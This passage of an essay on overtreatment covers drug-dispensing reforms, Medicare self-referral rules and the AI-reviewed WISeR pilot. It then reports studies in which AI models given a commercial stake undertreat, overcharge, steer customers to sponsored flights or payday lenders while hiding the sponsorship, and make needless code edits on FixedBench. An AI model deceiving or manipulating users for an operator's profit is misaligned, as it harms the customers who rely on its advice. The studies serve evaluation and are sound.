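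In July 2000, South Korea banned doctors from dispensing drugs and pharmacists from prescribing them. *Antibiotic Use Following a Korean National Policy to Prohibit Medication Dispensing by Physicians* (Park, Soumerai and colleagues, 2005) compared patients with viral illnesses, which antibiotics cannot cure, with patients who had bacterial ones. The share who received an antibiotic fell from 80.8% to 72.8% among viral patients, but only from 91.6% to 89.7% among bacterial patients.

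The reform therefore removed more needless prescriptions than useful ones. This was better than the result of the laboratory test by Greiner and colleagues, where separation also increased undertreatment. But doctors still prescribed antibiotics to nearly three-quarters of patients with viral infections, even though they no longer earned anything by selling the drugs. Korean doctors, like those in Johannesburg, may have feared losing patients.

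The reform was also expensive. *Pharmaceutical Reform and Physician Strikes in Korea* (Soonman Kwon, 2003) describes how doctors went on strike and won concessions. The government raised medical fees by roughly 40% in little more than a year and later exempted injections from the ban. Doctors also prescribed more brand-name drugs once they no longer profited from buying cheap ones. Drug makers could still reward doctors with secret rebates, and in 2010 South Korea began punishing the doctors who took them as well as the companies that paid.

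Korea's reform took effect across the whole country at once, which left no unreformed region for comparison. Taiwan introduced separation in stages, starting in Taipei and Kaohsiung in 1997, so *Impact of Separating Drug Prescribing and Dispensing on Provider Behaviour* (Chou, Yip and colleagues, 2003) could compare clinics in areas under the new rule with clinics in areas where it had not yet taken effect.

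A large loophole in the Taiwanese rule let clinics keep selling drugs if they employed a pharmacist on site. In clinics without a pharmacist, the chance that a visit ended with a prescription fell by 17–34% relative to the comparison areas, and drug spending per visit fell by 12–36%. Chou and colleagues found no effect in clinics with their own pharmacist.

In clinics that hired their own pharmacist, one person prescribed and another dispensed, as the reform intended, but the clinic kept the profit. The comparison between the two types of clinic is imperfect, because those that earned most from drugs had the most reason to hire a pharmacist. Still, if having a second person dispense the drugs were enough, separation probably wouldn't have failed completely in one group.

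Total spending per visit did not fall in either group, even though prescriptions were cheaper. The pattern is even clearer in China, where the government stopped rural health centres from charging more for drugs than they had paid, but let the centres keep both prescribing and selling them. Yi, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy*, found that drug revenue fell sharply, as planned, while inpatient care doubled. The increase seemed to come from the health centres rather than from sicker patients, so removing the profit on drugs had apparently shifted overtreatment to inpatient care.

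### Self-referral and the exception for a doctor's own practice

A doctor makes a *self-referral* when she sends a patient to a service in which she has a financial interest. In 1989 the US health department's inspector general reported that patients of doctors who owned or had invested in laboratories received 45% more laboratory tests than Medicare patients in general. Congress responded with the Stark law, named after its sponsor, Representative Pete Stark. The law at first barred doctors from referring Medicare patients to laboratories in which they had a stake. Congress later extended it to other services, including scans and radiotherapy.

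The law makes an exception for services that a doctor's own practice provides. The practice must bill for the service, one of its doctors must perform or supervise it, and it must usually take place in the building where the practice sees patients. Congress wanted a patient with a sore wrist to be able to get an X-ray on the spot. But the wording also covered scans on expensive machines, so a practice that could no longer profit from a scanning centre across town could buy its own scanner instead.

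The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined four kinds of service under this exception in reports published between 2012 and 2014.

| Service | Period | Growth among self-referring doctors | Growth among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scans | 2004–2010 | More than 80% | 12% |
| Pathology (laboratory examination of tissue) | 2004–2010 | More than doubled | About 38% |
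| Radiotherapy for prostate cancer | 2006–2010 | From 80,000 to 366,000 sessions | Slight fall |
| Physical therapy | 2004–2010 | Roughly none | About 41% |

These totals exaggerate the effect of ownership, because they grow whenever another practice buys a machine, even if no doctor changes her habits. The auditors also followed individual doctors. Those who began self-referring in 2009 ordered about 67% more MRI and CT scans in 2010 than in 2008, while doctors whose status did not change ordered fewer on average. The auditors estimated that self-referral led to 400,000 additional scans in 2010, which cost Medicare about $109 million.

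A practice may buy a scanner because it expects to need one, which would explain part of the 67%. The auditors didn't examine whether each scan was necessary. Ownership does not raise the use of every service, since physical therapy grew faster among doctors who had no stake in it.

Jean Mitchell, an economist at Georgetown University, provided stronger evidence on prostate cancer. In *Urologists' Use of Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* (2013), Mitchell matched 35 urology practices that acquired radiotherapy equipment with 35 that did not. The therapy, which shapes the beam around the tumour, is one of the most expensive treatments for the disease. The share of new patients who received it rose from 13.1% to 32.3% after practices acquired the equipment, and from 14.3% to 15.6% in the other practices over the same years. Mitchell also compared 11 self-referring practices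 with major cancer centres nearby. Use rose from 9% to 42% in the practices and stayed at about 8% in the centres.

Urologists do not usually give radiotherapy themselves. The practices employed radiation specialists to do it. Here too, one doctor recommended the treatment, another carried it out, and the practice that employed both collected the fee. Heebsh studied the same arrangement among cardiologists and heart surgeons who shared an employer.

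An earlier study by Mitchell gives some indication that the additional work was wasteful. Medicare pays for the examination of each tissue specimen from a prostate biopsy. *Urologists' Self-Referral for Pathology of Biopsy Specimens* (2012) found that urologists who profited from the examination billed for 4.3 more specimens per biopsy than others, who averaged about six. Yet their cancer detection rate was 12 percentage points lower, which suggests that they took biopsies from more men who were unlikely to have the disease.

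These studies compare doctors who used the Stark law's exception with doctors who did not, so none of them measures how many referrals the law prevented. The auditors recommended that Medicare mark self-referred scans on its bills, which would have made overuse easier to detect, but the health department rejected the idea.

### Reviewers who earn from refusals

Taiwan's rule and the Stark law both left the decision to treat with doctors. In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot that adds an outside reviewer. The pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections for back pain (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). In each state, a technology company uses AI to help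 judge whether a treatment meets Medicare's rules. A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays it.

The company never treats anyone, so the roles are fully separate. But it does have a stake. Under the payment rule in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company earns nothing for an approval, and for each refusal that stands it receives

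*B* × (1 − *d*) × 25% × *m*

Here *B* is what Medicare typically spends on the service in that region. The discount *d* is the share of such claims that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that the company earns nothing for savings that predate it. The multiplier *m* is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's quality score.

If a treatment usually costs Medicare $1,000 and the discount is 4%, a refusal earns the company $240, or $216 with the worst possible quality score. The company loses the payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and succeeds, or if Medicare pays the bill after an appeal.

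CMS argues that this rewards accuracy. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that a company receives at most one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor asks, and must pay to review every new request. A licensed clinician must also confirm each refusal. CMS audits the decisions and can withhold payment from a company that performs badly or remove it from the pilot.

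Whether these costs outweigh the reward depends on how many refusals doctors and patients contest. If refusing the $1,000 treatment costs the company an additional $60 in clinicians' time and repeat reviews, the company can still expect to come out ahead if the refusal has more than a one in four chance of standing. This calculation leaves out the risk of losing the contract, which may be the stronger deterrent. The quality score is a weak deterrent because it can reduce the payment by at most a tenth.

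A refusal can also stand because the patient gives up or the doctor decides the paperwork isn't worth it, even if the treatment was needed. Tahir interviewed Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who needs regular spinal injections and said he might go to Kansas for them. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* reports that Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, offered to pay about $600 for an injection himself after three refusals. Under the payment rule, a patient who goes elsewhere counts the same as one who never needed the treatment.

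### How often the companies refuse

CMS has published little about the companies' decisions. The best figures come from internal CMS records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency. Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which reviews requests in Washington State, refused more than it approved.

Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that the company approved about 62% of requests in Texas at first and 84% after a physician's review. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* compares these figures with an approval rate of more than 92% in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, where insurers have long required advance approval.

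A lower approval rate can arise without bias. CMS chose these services because it believed doctors overused them, so even a reviewer with no stake should refuse more often than an insurer that reviews every kind of care. Some refusals also reflect missing documents, as Virtix explained. This would fit the rise from 62% to 84% in Texas if doctors supplied more evidence in between.

Successful appeals are not conclusive either. The surgical practice in Washington State that BBC Science Focus visited had won every appeal it submitted. In Medicare Advantage, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that 67% of appealed refusals were overturned, but that appeals are rare. Doctors presumably appeal the cases they expect to win. The error rate among uncontested refusals could be much lower, or about the same if most doctors lack the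 time to appeal. To find out, CMS would have to ask independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals and approvals, without telling them what the company decided or basing their pay on what they decide.

### Complaints and the agency's reply

Many complaints concern delay. CMS says companies should answer requests within 72 hours, but the records include one that waited 83 days. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that procedures once completed in about two weeks took four to eight weeks just to be approved. One provider in Ohio wrote to CMS that patients were "crying in pain" as they waited.

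The payment rule probably did not cause most of these delays, because a company earns nothing by leaving a request unanswered. The rushed start is a better explanation. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A company that cared only about fees for refusals would be unlikely to offer that.

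Other complaints are about the decisions themselves. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told Tahir that a reviewer refused a patient's operation because of numbness, although Webb had recorded four times that the patient had none. Some doctors blame AI for errors like this, but the companies reply that their AI cannot refuse anything. Virtix told The Spokesman-Review that it uses AI only to approve requests and that a physician decides each refusal. The chief executive of Humata Health, which covers Oklahoma, says the same of its system.

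If so, the AI is the part of the arrangement least able to refuse necessary care. But the company decides how much evidence the AI needs to approve a request, and employs the clinicians who review the requests it doesn't approve. Those clinicians may correct the AI's mistakes, but the company still earns more when they refuse a request.

CMS itself had doubts about some of the decisions. Hanson quotes letters in which the agency warned four of the six companies about backlogs, missing letters or other failings. In March it told Virtix that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the rules. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

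CMS publicly defends the pilot. Abe Sutton, who runs the office responsible for it, told Tahir that the pilot "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care" and that CMS was resolving the payment backlog in Arizona. He also acknowledged that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. The agency promised "corrective action" against slow companies. Since July, it has let doctors skip the reviews if they submitted at least ten requests and at least 90% were approved.

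Congress may end the experiment before anyone measures its effects. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had already approved a ban on funding the pilot, and the law that pays for it expires on 11 December 2026. Researchers could eventually compare the six states with the other 44, which have no such reviews, but in June House Democrats complained that CMS had not yet released comprehensive data (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). The evidence so far that the companies refuse too much is their incentive to refuse, high refusal rates and individual cases. These make a bias towards refusal plausible but do not show how large it is.

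### Why some reforms worked and others did not

Medicare had used outside reviewers before without paying them to refuse requests. In 2014, it began requiring advance approval for certain patients who take regular, non-emergency ambulance rides, often to dialysis. Its usual regional contractors did the reviews, and Hanson notes that Medicare pays them for the cost of reviewing, not from the savings. Evaluators at the research company Mathematica found that spending on the rides fell by more than half. CMS's 2025 Federal Register notice announcing WISeR cites evidence that emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths did not rise as a result.

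The need for an ambulance is easier to judge than the need for back pain treatment, because a reviewer can often tell from the records whether a patient could have travelled by car. The earlier program is therefore an imperfect comparison for WISeR, but it shows that an outside reviewer can prevent a great deal of overtreatment without a share of the savings. This weakens the case for offering reviewers a share.

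Another reform changed what Medicare pays for a treatment without changing who decides whether a patient needs it. Skin substitutes, which doctors place on wounds that do not heal, account for the vast majority of spending on the services in WISeR. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* attributes most of the growth in that spending to rising prices, which advance approval does not affect. On the day the pilot began, CMS also introduced a flat rate of $127.14 per square centimetre for these products. Think Global Health reports that the new rate should cut spending on them by 90% and save almost $20 billion a year. If that forecast is even roughly right, the lower price will save far more on skin substitutes than reviewers could by refusing individual requests.

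In these reforms, where the profit went mattered more than whether a second person carried out the treatment. Prescriptions fell in Taiwan's clinics when the income from drugs went to an independent pharmacy, but not when it went to a pharmacist the clinic employed. American urologists stayed within the Stark law by bringing the radiotherapy machine and its operator into the practice. In both cases, an exception allowed in-house services for the patient's convenience, and the businesses that gained most from treatment had the most reason to use it.

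Even a rule without such gaps restricts only the service it covers. Chinese health centres replaced lost drug income with hospital stays, and American hospitals facing stricter reviewers can use their own AI to raise revenue elsewhere. Evaluators who measure only drug spending, or only the number of approved injections, will judge such a reform a success. Removing the profit also doesn't change what doctors believe or what they think patients expect, which is probably why doctors still prescribed antibiotics to most Korean patients with a virus.

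## AI systems given a reason to mislead

Researchers can give an AI model a stake in what it recommends by writing one sentence into its instructions. They can then change that sentence and run the same case again, which they can't do with a doctor. Most of the experiments use either the laboratory market of Dulleck and colleagues or an online shop that earns more on some products than on others.

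### Claude as the expert

Erlei put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, into the market with large and small treatments. Four experts competed for four clients in a single round. Each expert set its prices, learned every client's problem, and chose a treatment and a bill. Erlei told some copies of Claude to maximise their own payoff, others to care only about fairness between themselves and the client, and others to maximise the total payoff of both. He gave a fourth group no objective.

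When Claude also played the clients, none bought unless the experts were liable. The experts charged too much, and the clients expected them to cheat, often correctly. Expert copies that pursued their own payoff almost always undertreated and overcharged, and those with no objective also cheated often. Under liability, every client bought, and experts and clients earned 3 each on average.

Claude followed its objectives literally. Under liability, copies that maximised the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time, because overcharging moves money from client to expert without changing the total. Copies with a fairness objective charged the honest price 98% of the time.

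Erlei then recruited people as clients. Some faced human experts, and others faced copies of Claude instructed to maximise their human owner's payoff.

| Rule | Expert | Clients who bought | Client's average income | Expert's average income | Share of highest possible income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Person | 66% | 1.9 | 0.8 | 61% |
| None | Claude | 44% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 37% |
| Liability | Person | 78% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 84% |
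| Liability | Claude | 78% | 1.9 | 3.1 | 84% |

A client who stays away gets 1.6, so without any rule Claude's clients would have done better if they had all stayed away. The owners still earned more than human experts did. Liability removed the efficiency loss, but Claude's higher prices moved much of the clients' income to the owners.

One version of the test shows why verifiability did little to help. Erlei gave some copies of Claude a record of 300 choices by human clients. These copies charged 8 for the large treatment and 4 for the small one, a markup of 2 on each, and 67% of clients bought, about as many as bought from people. The equal markups did not make Claude honest, because it gave every client the small treatment even though it would have earned the same on either. This hurt clients whom the fair-looking prices had attracted.

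All of this cheating was undertreatment or overcharging. Claude's prices never made the large treatment the more profitable one, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would sell unnecessary work for money.

### Disclosing the objective

In the next experiment, human experts could play for themselves or hand their pricing and treatment decisions to Claude. A large majority handed them over, and more did so when they could also choose Claude's objective. A small majority of those experts picked an objective that took the client's payoff into account, usually the total payoff.

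Erlei told some clients which objective each expert's model had and kept it from others. These are the results with neither liability nor verifiability:

| Objectives open to experts | Clients see the objective | Clients who bought | Client's average income | Expert's average income | Share of highest possible income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 | 74% |
| Free choice | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 52% |
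| Own payoff only | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Own payoff only | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 51% |

Disclosing the models' objectives worked by changing which experts clients chose. When clients could not see the objectives, 53% chose a model that served only its owner, because it charged less. Disclosure cut that share to 11% and raised the share choosing a model that maximised the total payoff from 20% to 58%. When every model served only its owner, disclosure kept some clients out of the market and sent others to human experts who had not handed over their decisions to a model, raising the share who chose a human expert from 20% to 53%. Clients earned more as a result, but mostly at the experts' expense, and total income barely changed.

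Claude both recommended and performed the intervention throughout, and its owner kept the profit. The objective Claude followed changed, and clients could read it. Giving the agent a different objective that clients can read is an alternative to separating the two roles. Medicine lacks this alternative because a dentist cannot reliably show her patients what motivates her.

Clients may not be able to trust such a disclosure outside the laboratory. Erlei's clients saw the true objective, and the experts chose it without knowing that clients might see it. An operator who expected customers to read the objective could publish one and run another. This would be tempting, since experts earned the most when their models served only them and clients did not know (last row of the table). Erlei suggests that disclosure may need some regulation behind it to be credible.

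### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

An expert that plays only one round has no reason to protect its reputation, so Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the market for 16 rounds in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both experts and clients. In some versions clients could recognise experts from earlier rounds, in some they could verify the treatment, and in some they could do both. The table gives the share of big problems that experts undertreated, with the human results of Dulleck and colleagues for comparison.

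| Expert | Neither | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The instructed objective mattered far more than reputation or verifiability. The AI clients were partly responsible because they looked at the price level and ignored the markups, so they kept buying from cheap experts even after losing money. Competition lowered prices but did not make the experts honest. In most versions, an expert who attracted any clients in a round attracted about three of the four.

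The kinder objectives also caused problems. Experts that maximised the total payoff often charged less than the treatment cost them, and in the market with neither rule they lost about 0.8 per round, which no operator could sustain. Experts instructed to be fair came closer to covering their costs, but they overtreated more. Fairness can encourage overtreatment because a needless large treatment usually leaves the client with less, which narrows the gap when he would otherwise earn more than the expert.

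Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the table. First, telling a model to maximise the total payoff comes close to telling it which treatment to choose, so a strong effect is unsurprising. Second, the version with no objective was hardly neutral, because its prompt told GPT-5.1 to find a strategy for the game and reminded it that it had no legal obligation to solve the client's problem. A company's assistant would not normally receive that reminder, so the 100% rate is a poor guide to what a model does when nobody mentions a stake.

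The income figures need more caution than the undertreatment rates. Erlei and Meub report that reputation reduced total income when experts pursued their own payoff. But these experts undertreated every big problem with or without reputation, so about half the buyers should have had their problem solved in either case. The reported prices and incomes imply that about 69% did without reputation and 48% with it. The mix of big and small problems probably differed between the two versions, which would explain the drop in income even if reputation had no effect.

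### Advisers that add their own bias

When an adviser only sends a message, the client has a chance to correct for the adviser's bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models as advisers: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K3. Each model saw a true value between 0 and 1 and was told it would do best if the client chose that value plus a fixed bias.

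The models gave precise numbers, whereas cheap-talk theory predicts vague statements such as "a little" or "a lot". The numbers were usually the true value plus the model's own bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A client who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

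At least some of the models could have played the vaguer strategy. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the theory allowed, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 did so in 65–80%, and the four older models almost never did.

But being vague would not have helped the models here. The "client" was a statistical program that had learned what each model's messages meant by comparing them with the true values. With such a client, an adviser does worse by being vague than by giving a number the client can correct. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

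The buyer of a credence good is in a worse position than this program because he never sees the true values. He can correct the advice only if he learns the bias another way, such as from the operator's price list. If he accepts the reported number as accurate, the misleading advice has its intended effect.

The two games offer different moves, which may help explain why the advisers' reports were nearly transparent while the experts undertreated almost everyone. In the market without rules, an expert saves 4 each time it gives the small treatment to a client with a big problem, and the client cannot undo it. In the adviser game, the model can only send a message, and a client who knows how it exaggerates will correct for that. In both games, the models mostly took the obvious step towards the payoff in their instructions. Differences between the models may also explain part of the contrast,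 since neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor GPT-5.1 was among the eight advisers. A maintenance agent whose owner can correct for the way it reports faults might still choose the more profitable repair.

### Sponsored flights and needless services

Both games spell out everyone's payoffs, which a company's instructions rarely do. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a more ordinary job, helping customers book flights. They told the models in their instructions that some airlines paid the company a commission, and encouraged but did not require them to favour those airlines. When the customer asked for a recommendation, the model had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much and was otherwise no better.

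Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Because the company had asked for this, the rates measure how often a model goes along with an employer against a customer's interests, not whether it would favour a sponsor on its own initiative.

Another of their tests is closer to overtreatment. A student asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve by itself, and its instructions encouraged it to promote paid study services when the student needed them. All the models tried to solve the problem. Most of those outside the GPT family also recommended a service at least some of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 31% of trials.

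The models misled customers by leaving out information about sponsorship. In a further test, customers asked for a particular flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. When they mentioned a sponsored flight, GPT-5.1 didn't disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus didn't 98% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers.

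Instructions to serve the customer did not reliably help. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, both models mostly recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, in many cases more than 90% of the time. In the market game, however, a one-sentence objective had almost eliminated undertreatment by GPT-5.1. The results probably differed because the flight assistant's instructions still included a conflicting request to favour sponsors. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended the sponsored flight less often whichever side it was told to favour. An operator that adds "put the customer first" to a sales prompt would need to test how the instruction affects its own model.

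### Asking for a comparison table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten models that anyone can download, including several versions of Qwen and Gemma. It also tested four short additions to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
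|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request, which asks for a table and gives the model a rule for choosing, worked best. The rule alone accounts for most of the reduction. It works because a traveller knows what he wants and can see the prices. The owner of a program could ask an agent for a table of possible repairs, but the agent would still be the one judging whether the code needs any of them.

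The exact rates depend on which model grades the replies. On the same replies from the ten downloadable models, one grader counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, another 65% and a third 71%. By all three graders' counts, the request for a table brought the rate below 2%.

The size of the commission hardly mattered. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by only a few percentage points, sometimes downwards, while raising the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. Wu and colleagues likewise found that models responded more consistently to the cost of the purchase relative to the customer's wealth than to the commission. Heart surgeons who had lost more income did more bypasses, but these models seem to respond much more to the request to favour a sponsor than to how much the sponsor pays. If so, cutting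 an operator's profit on each sale would change the advice only if the operator then rewrote the instructions.

In another test by Maier and colleagues, the customer described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten other models did so in 96% of theirs. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that named a lender or a payday loan as promotion, even if it was a warning, but they checked a sample by hand and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%.

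### Whether clients follow the advice

Biased advice does harm only if someone acts on it, and *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) offers travel companies a way to measure whether customers act on such advice from the companies' own AI sales agents. A small Qwen model instructed to maximise commission wrote a sales message for each travel package. A second model played the traveller and rated the package's fit and risk, the message's trustworthiness and the offer's urgency. A fixed formula turned those ratings into a decision to buy or decline. The simulated traveller then judged the same package from a bare factual description.

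Liu tested 143 cases in which the traveller was close to undecided. When a larger Qwen model played the traveller, the sales messages led to 11 more purchases than the factual descriptions, an increase of 7.7 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B, they led to five more, an increase of 3.5 points that could be chance. In a larger sample of 270 cases, the increase was clearer, at 3.0 points.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the commission, because a seller instructed to serve the traveller might also be more persuasive than a bare description. Liu prepared such instructions but did not use them in this comparison. The test also keeps the package fixed, so it does not measure whether the seller steers travellers towards particular packages. Liu states that the figures are not direct evidence about real customers.

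Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first and described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade readers to choose them, 61.2% did, with similar results for all five models tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B).

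Warning readers and labelling the sponsored books reduced the rate only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Disclosure had worked much better in Erlei's market, where clients learned from it which of several experts would serve them and could switch. Salvi's readers had only one chatbot, and they learned from the label that somebody had a stake but not where to find better advice. A notice that a repair agent's operator earns money from repairs would probably do as little for a customer who has no other agent to ask.

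The readers did not necessarily get worse books. Sponsorship was random, and readers who had used the persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar for it. A reader can judge a book by reading it, whereas the owner of a program may never learn whether it needed a patch.

### From an instructed stake to a real one

Nearly all of these experiments stated the stake in the model's instructions. They are therefore most informative about operators that do the same, as a travel site with a sponsorship deal might. An operator could instead never mention money to its agent but lower the threshold for a repair, or keep whichever version of the agent sells more. The experiments are less informative about these cases, where the agent's instructions might look entirely innocent.

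The models may also have cheated because they recognised a game and played it as one. Erlei's results count somewhat against this, since Claude undertreated human clients even after Erlei told it that its choices would affect real people's pay. But the same prompt told Claude to care only about its owner's earnings. An operator who gave a deployed agent such a blunt order would run some risk that customers or regulators would find it.

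The market games could understate the problem because diagnosis in them is free and always correct, so a model that gives the wrong treatment does so despite having the right diagnosis. Real bug reports are often ambiguous, and a stake in the repair could sway an agent's judgment in doubtful cases without the agent ever choosing a repair it had judged unnecessary. Training that discourages open cheating might do little to prevent this.

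Differences between models also make it risky to apply these rates to another system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and in the flight test Grok 4.1 Fast chose the sponsor about three times as often as Claude 4.5 Opus. An operator could get a more relevant figure by running its own agent on the same archived bug reports with and without its commercial instructions, then having engineers judge whether each patch was needed, without telling them which run it came from.

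## AI systems with nothing to gain from intervening

A coding agent can make needless changes even when nobody profits from them and its instructions never mention money. Gloaguen and colleagues showed this in May 2026 with a test called FixedBench, in which the right response to every bug report is to leave the code alone.

### Reports of bugs that no longer exist

Outdated bug reports are common. Two users may report the same fault, or a programmer may fix a fault without closing the report. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of all bug reports.

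Gloaguen and colleagues built FixedBench from 200 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bug reports from open-source Python programs. Each task comes with the patch that fixed the bug and tests that confirm the fix. Normally an agent receives the faulty code and has to repair it. In FixedBench, they applied the correct patch before giving the agent the original bug report. The agent could add tests, comments or documentation, but they counted any change to the working code as a failure.

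The agent could run the program, and the project's history showed that the latest change had fixed the bug. Even so, the five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B) changed the code in 35–65% of tasks. Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 65% of tasks. This rate fell to 50% when the agent had no project history and had to set up the program itself, and rose only to 73% when the project already included a test showing that the bug was gone.

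FixedBench measures overtreatment more directly than most studies of doctors can, because the correct repair was already in place. Its rates may still be somewhat too high, because it counts fixing a similar problem instead of the reported one as a failure, even if the other problem was real. This happened in 87% of the Sonnet 4.6 runs that ended in a needless edit. FixedBench also has no human comparison, and a programmer given only a bug report might assume that somebody wanted a change.

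### Four ways to ask

Gloaguen and colleagues tried four instructions on two of the models. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, say so and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

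Reproducing a bug means making it happen again. An agent that tries this and fails has good evidence that there is nothing to repair, so the third instruction should have helped. It made no difference to Sonnet 4.6's performance and worsened GPT-5.4 mini's.

Under the third instruction, Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already fixed, almost as often as under the fourth (81%). But it left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs, so in at least 14% it edited the code despite acknowledging the fix. The fourth instruction worked mainly because it told the agent that making no change was an acceptable result.

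When Sonnet 4.6 received only the bug report, it made most of its needless edits simply because it did not recognize that the bug was gone. It acknowledged this in 91% of the runs where it left the code alone, but in only 26% of those where it made a needless edit. It also checked the project's history about half as often in the runs that ended in an edit. These figures are approximate because another model classified the runs and did not always agree with human readers.

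Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason barely helped. The model left the code alone in 61.5% of tasks at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agent needs to be told it may abstain rather than given more time to reason.

The fourth instruction did not make the models worse at repairing new bugs. Sonnet 4.6 fixed 72.5% of them with the instruction and 72% without it, and GPT-5.4 mini fixed 65.5% with it and 60.8% without it. An operator who tested only new and already solved bugs would probably adopt the instruction for every report.

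### When leaving the code alone is wrong

The instruction to abstain or fix did harm when an earlier repair had failed. Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 tasks in which a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had written a patch that did not solve the problem. They applied the patch and gave the agent the original report. With the report alone, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code unchanged in 77.3% of these tasks, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70.7%. Adding the instruction raised these rates to 93.6% and 81.3%.

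Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on which reports the agent receives. Suppose every report concerns either a solved bug or a partly solved one, and a needless edit costs as much as a missed repair. Let *s* be the share of reports about solved bugs. For GPT-5.4 mini, the instruction prevents a needless edit in 28 of every 100 solved cases (88.5 − 60.5) and causes a missed repair in 16.3 of every 100 partly solved ones (93.6 − 77.3). It reduces the total number of errors if

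28 · *s* > 16.3 · (1 − *s*)

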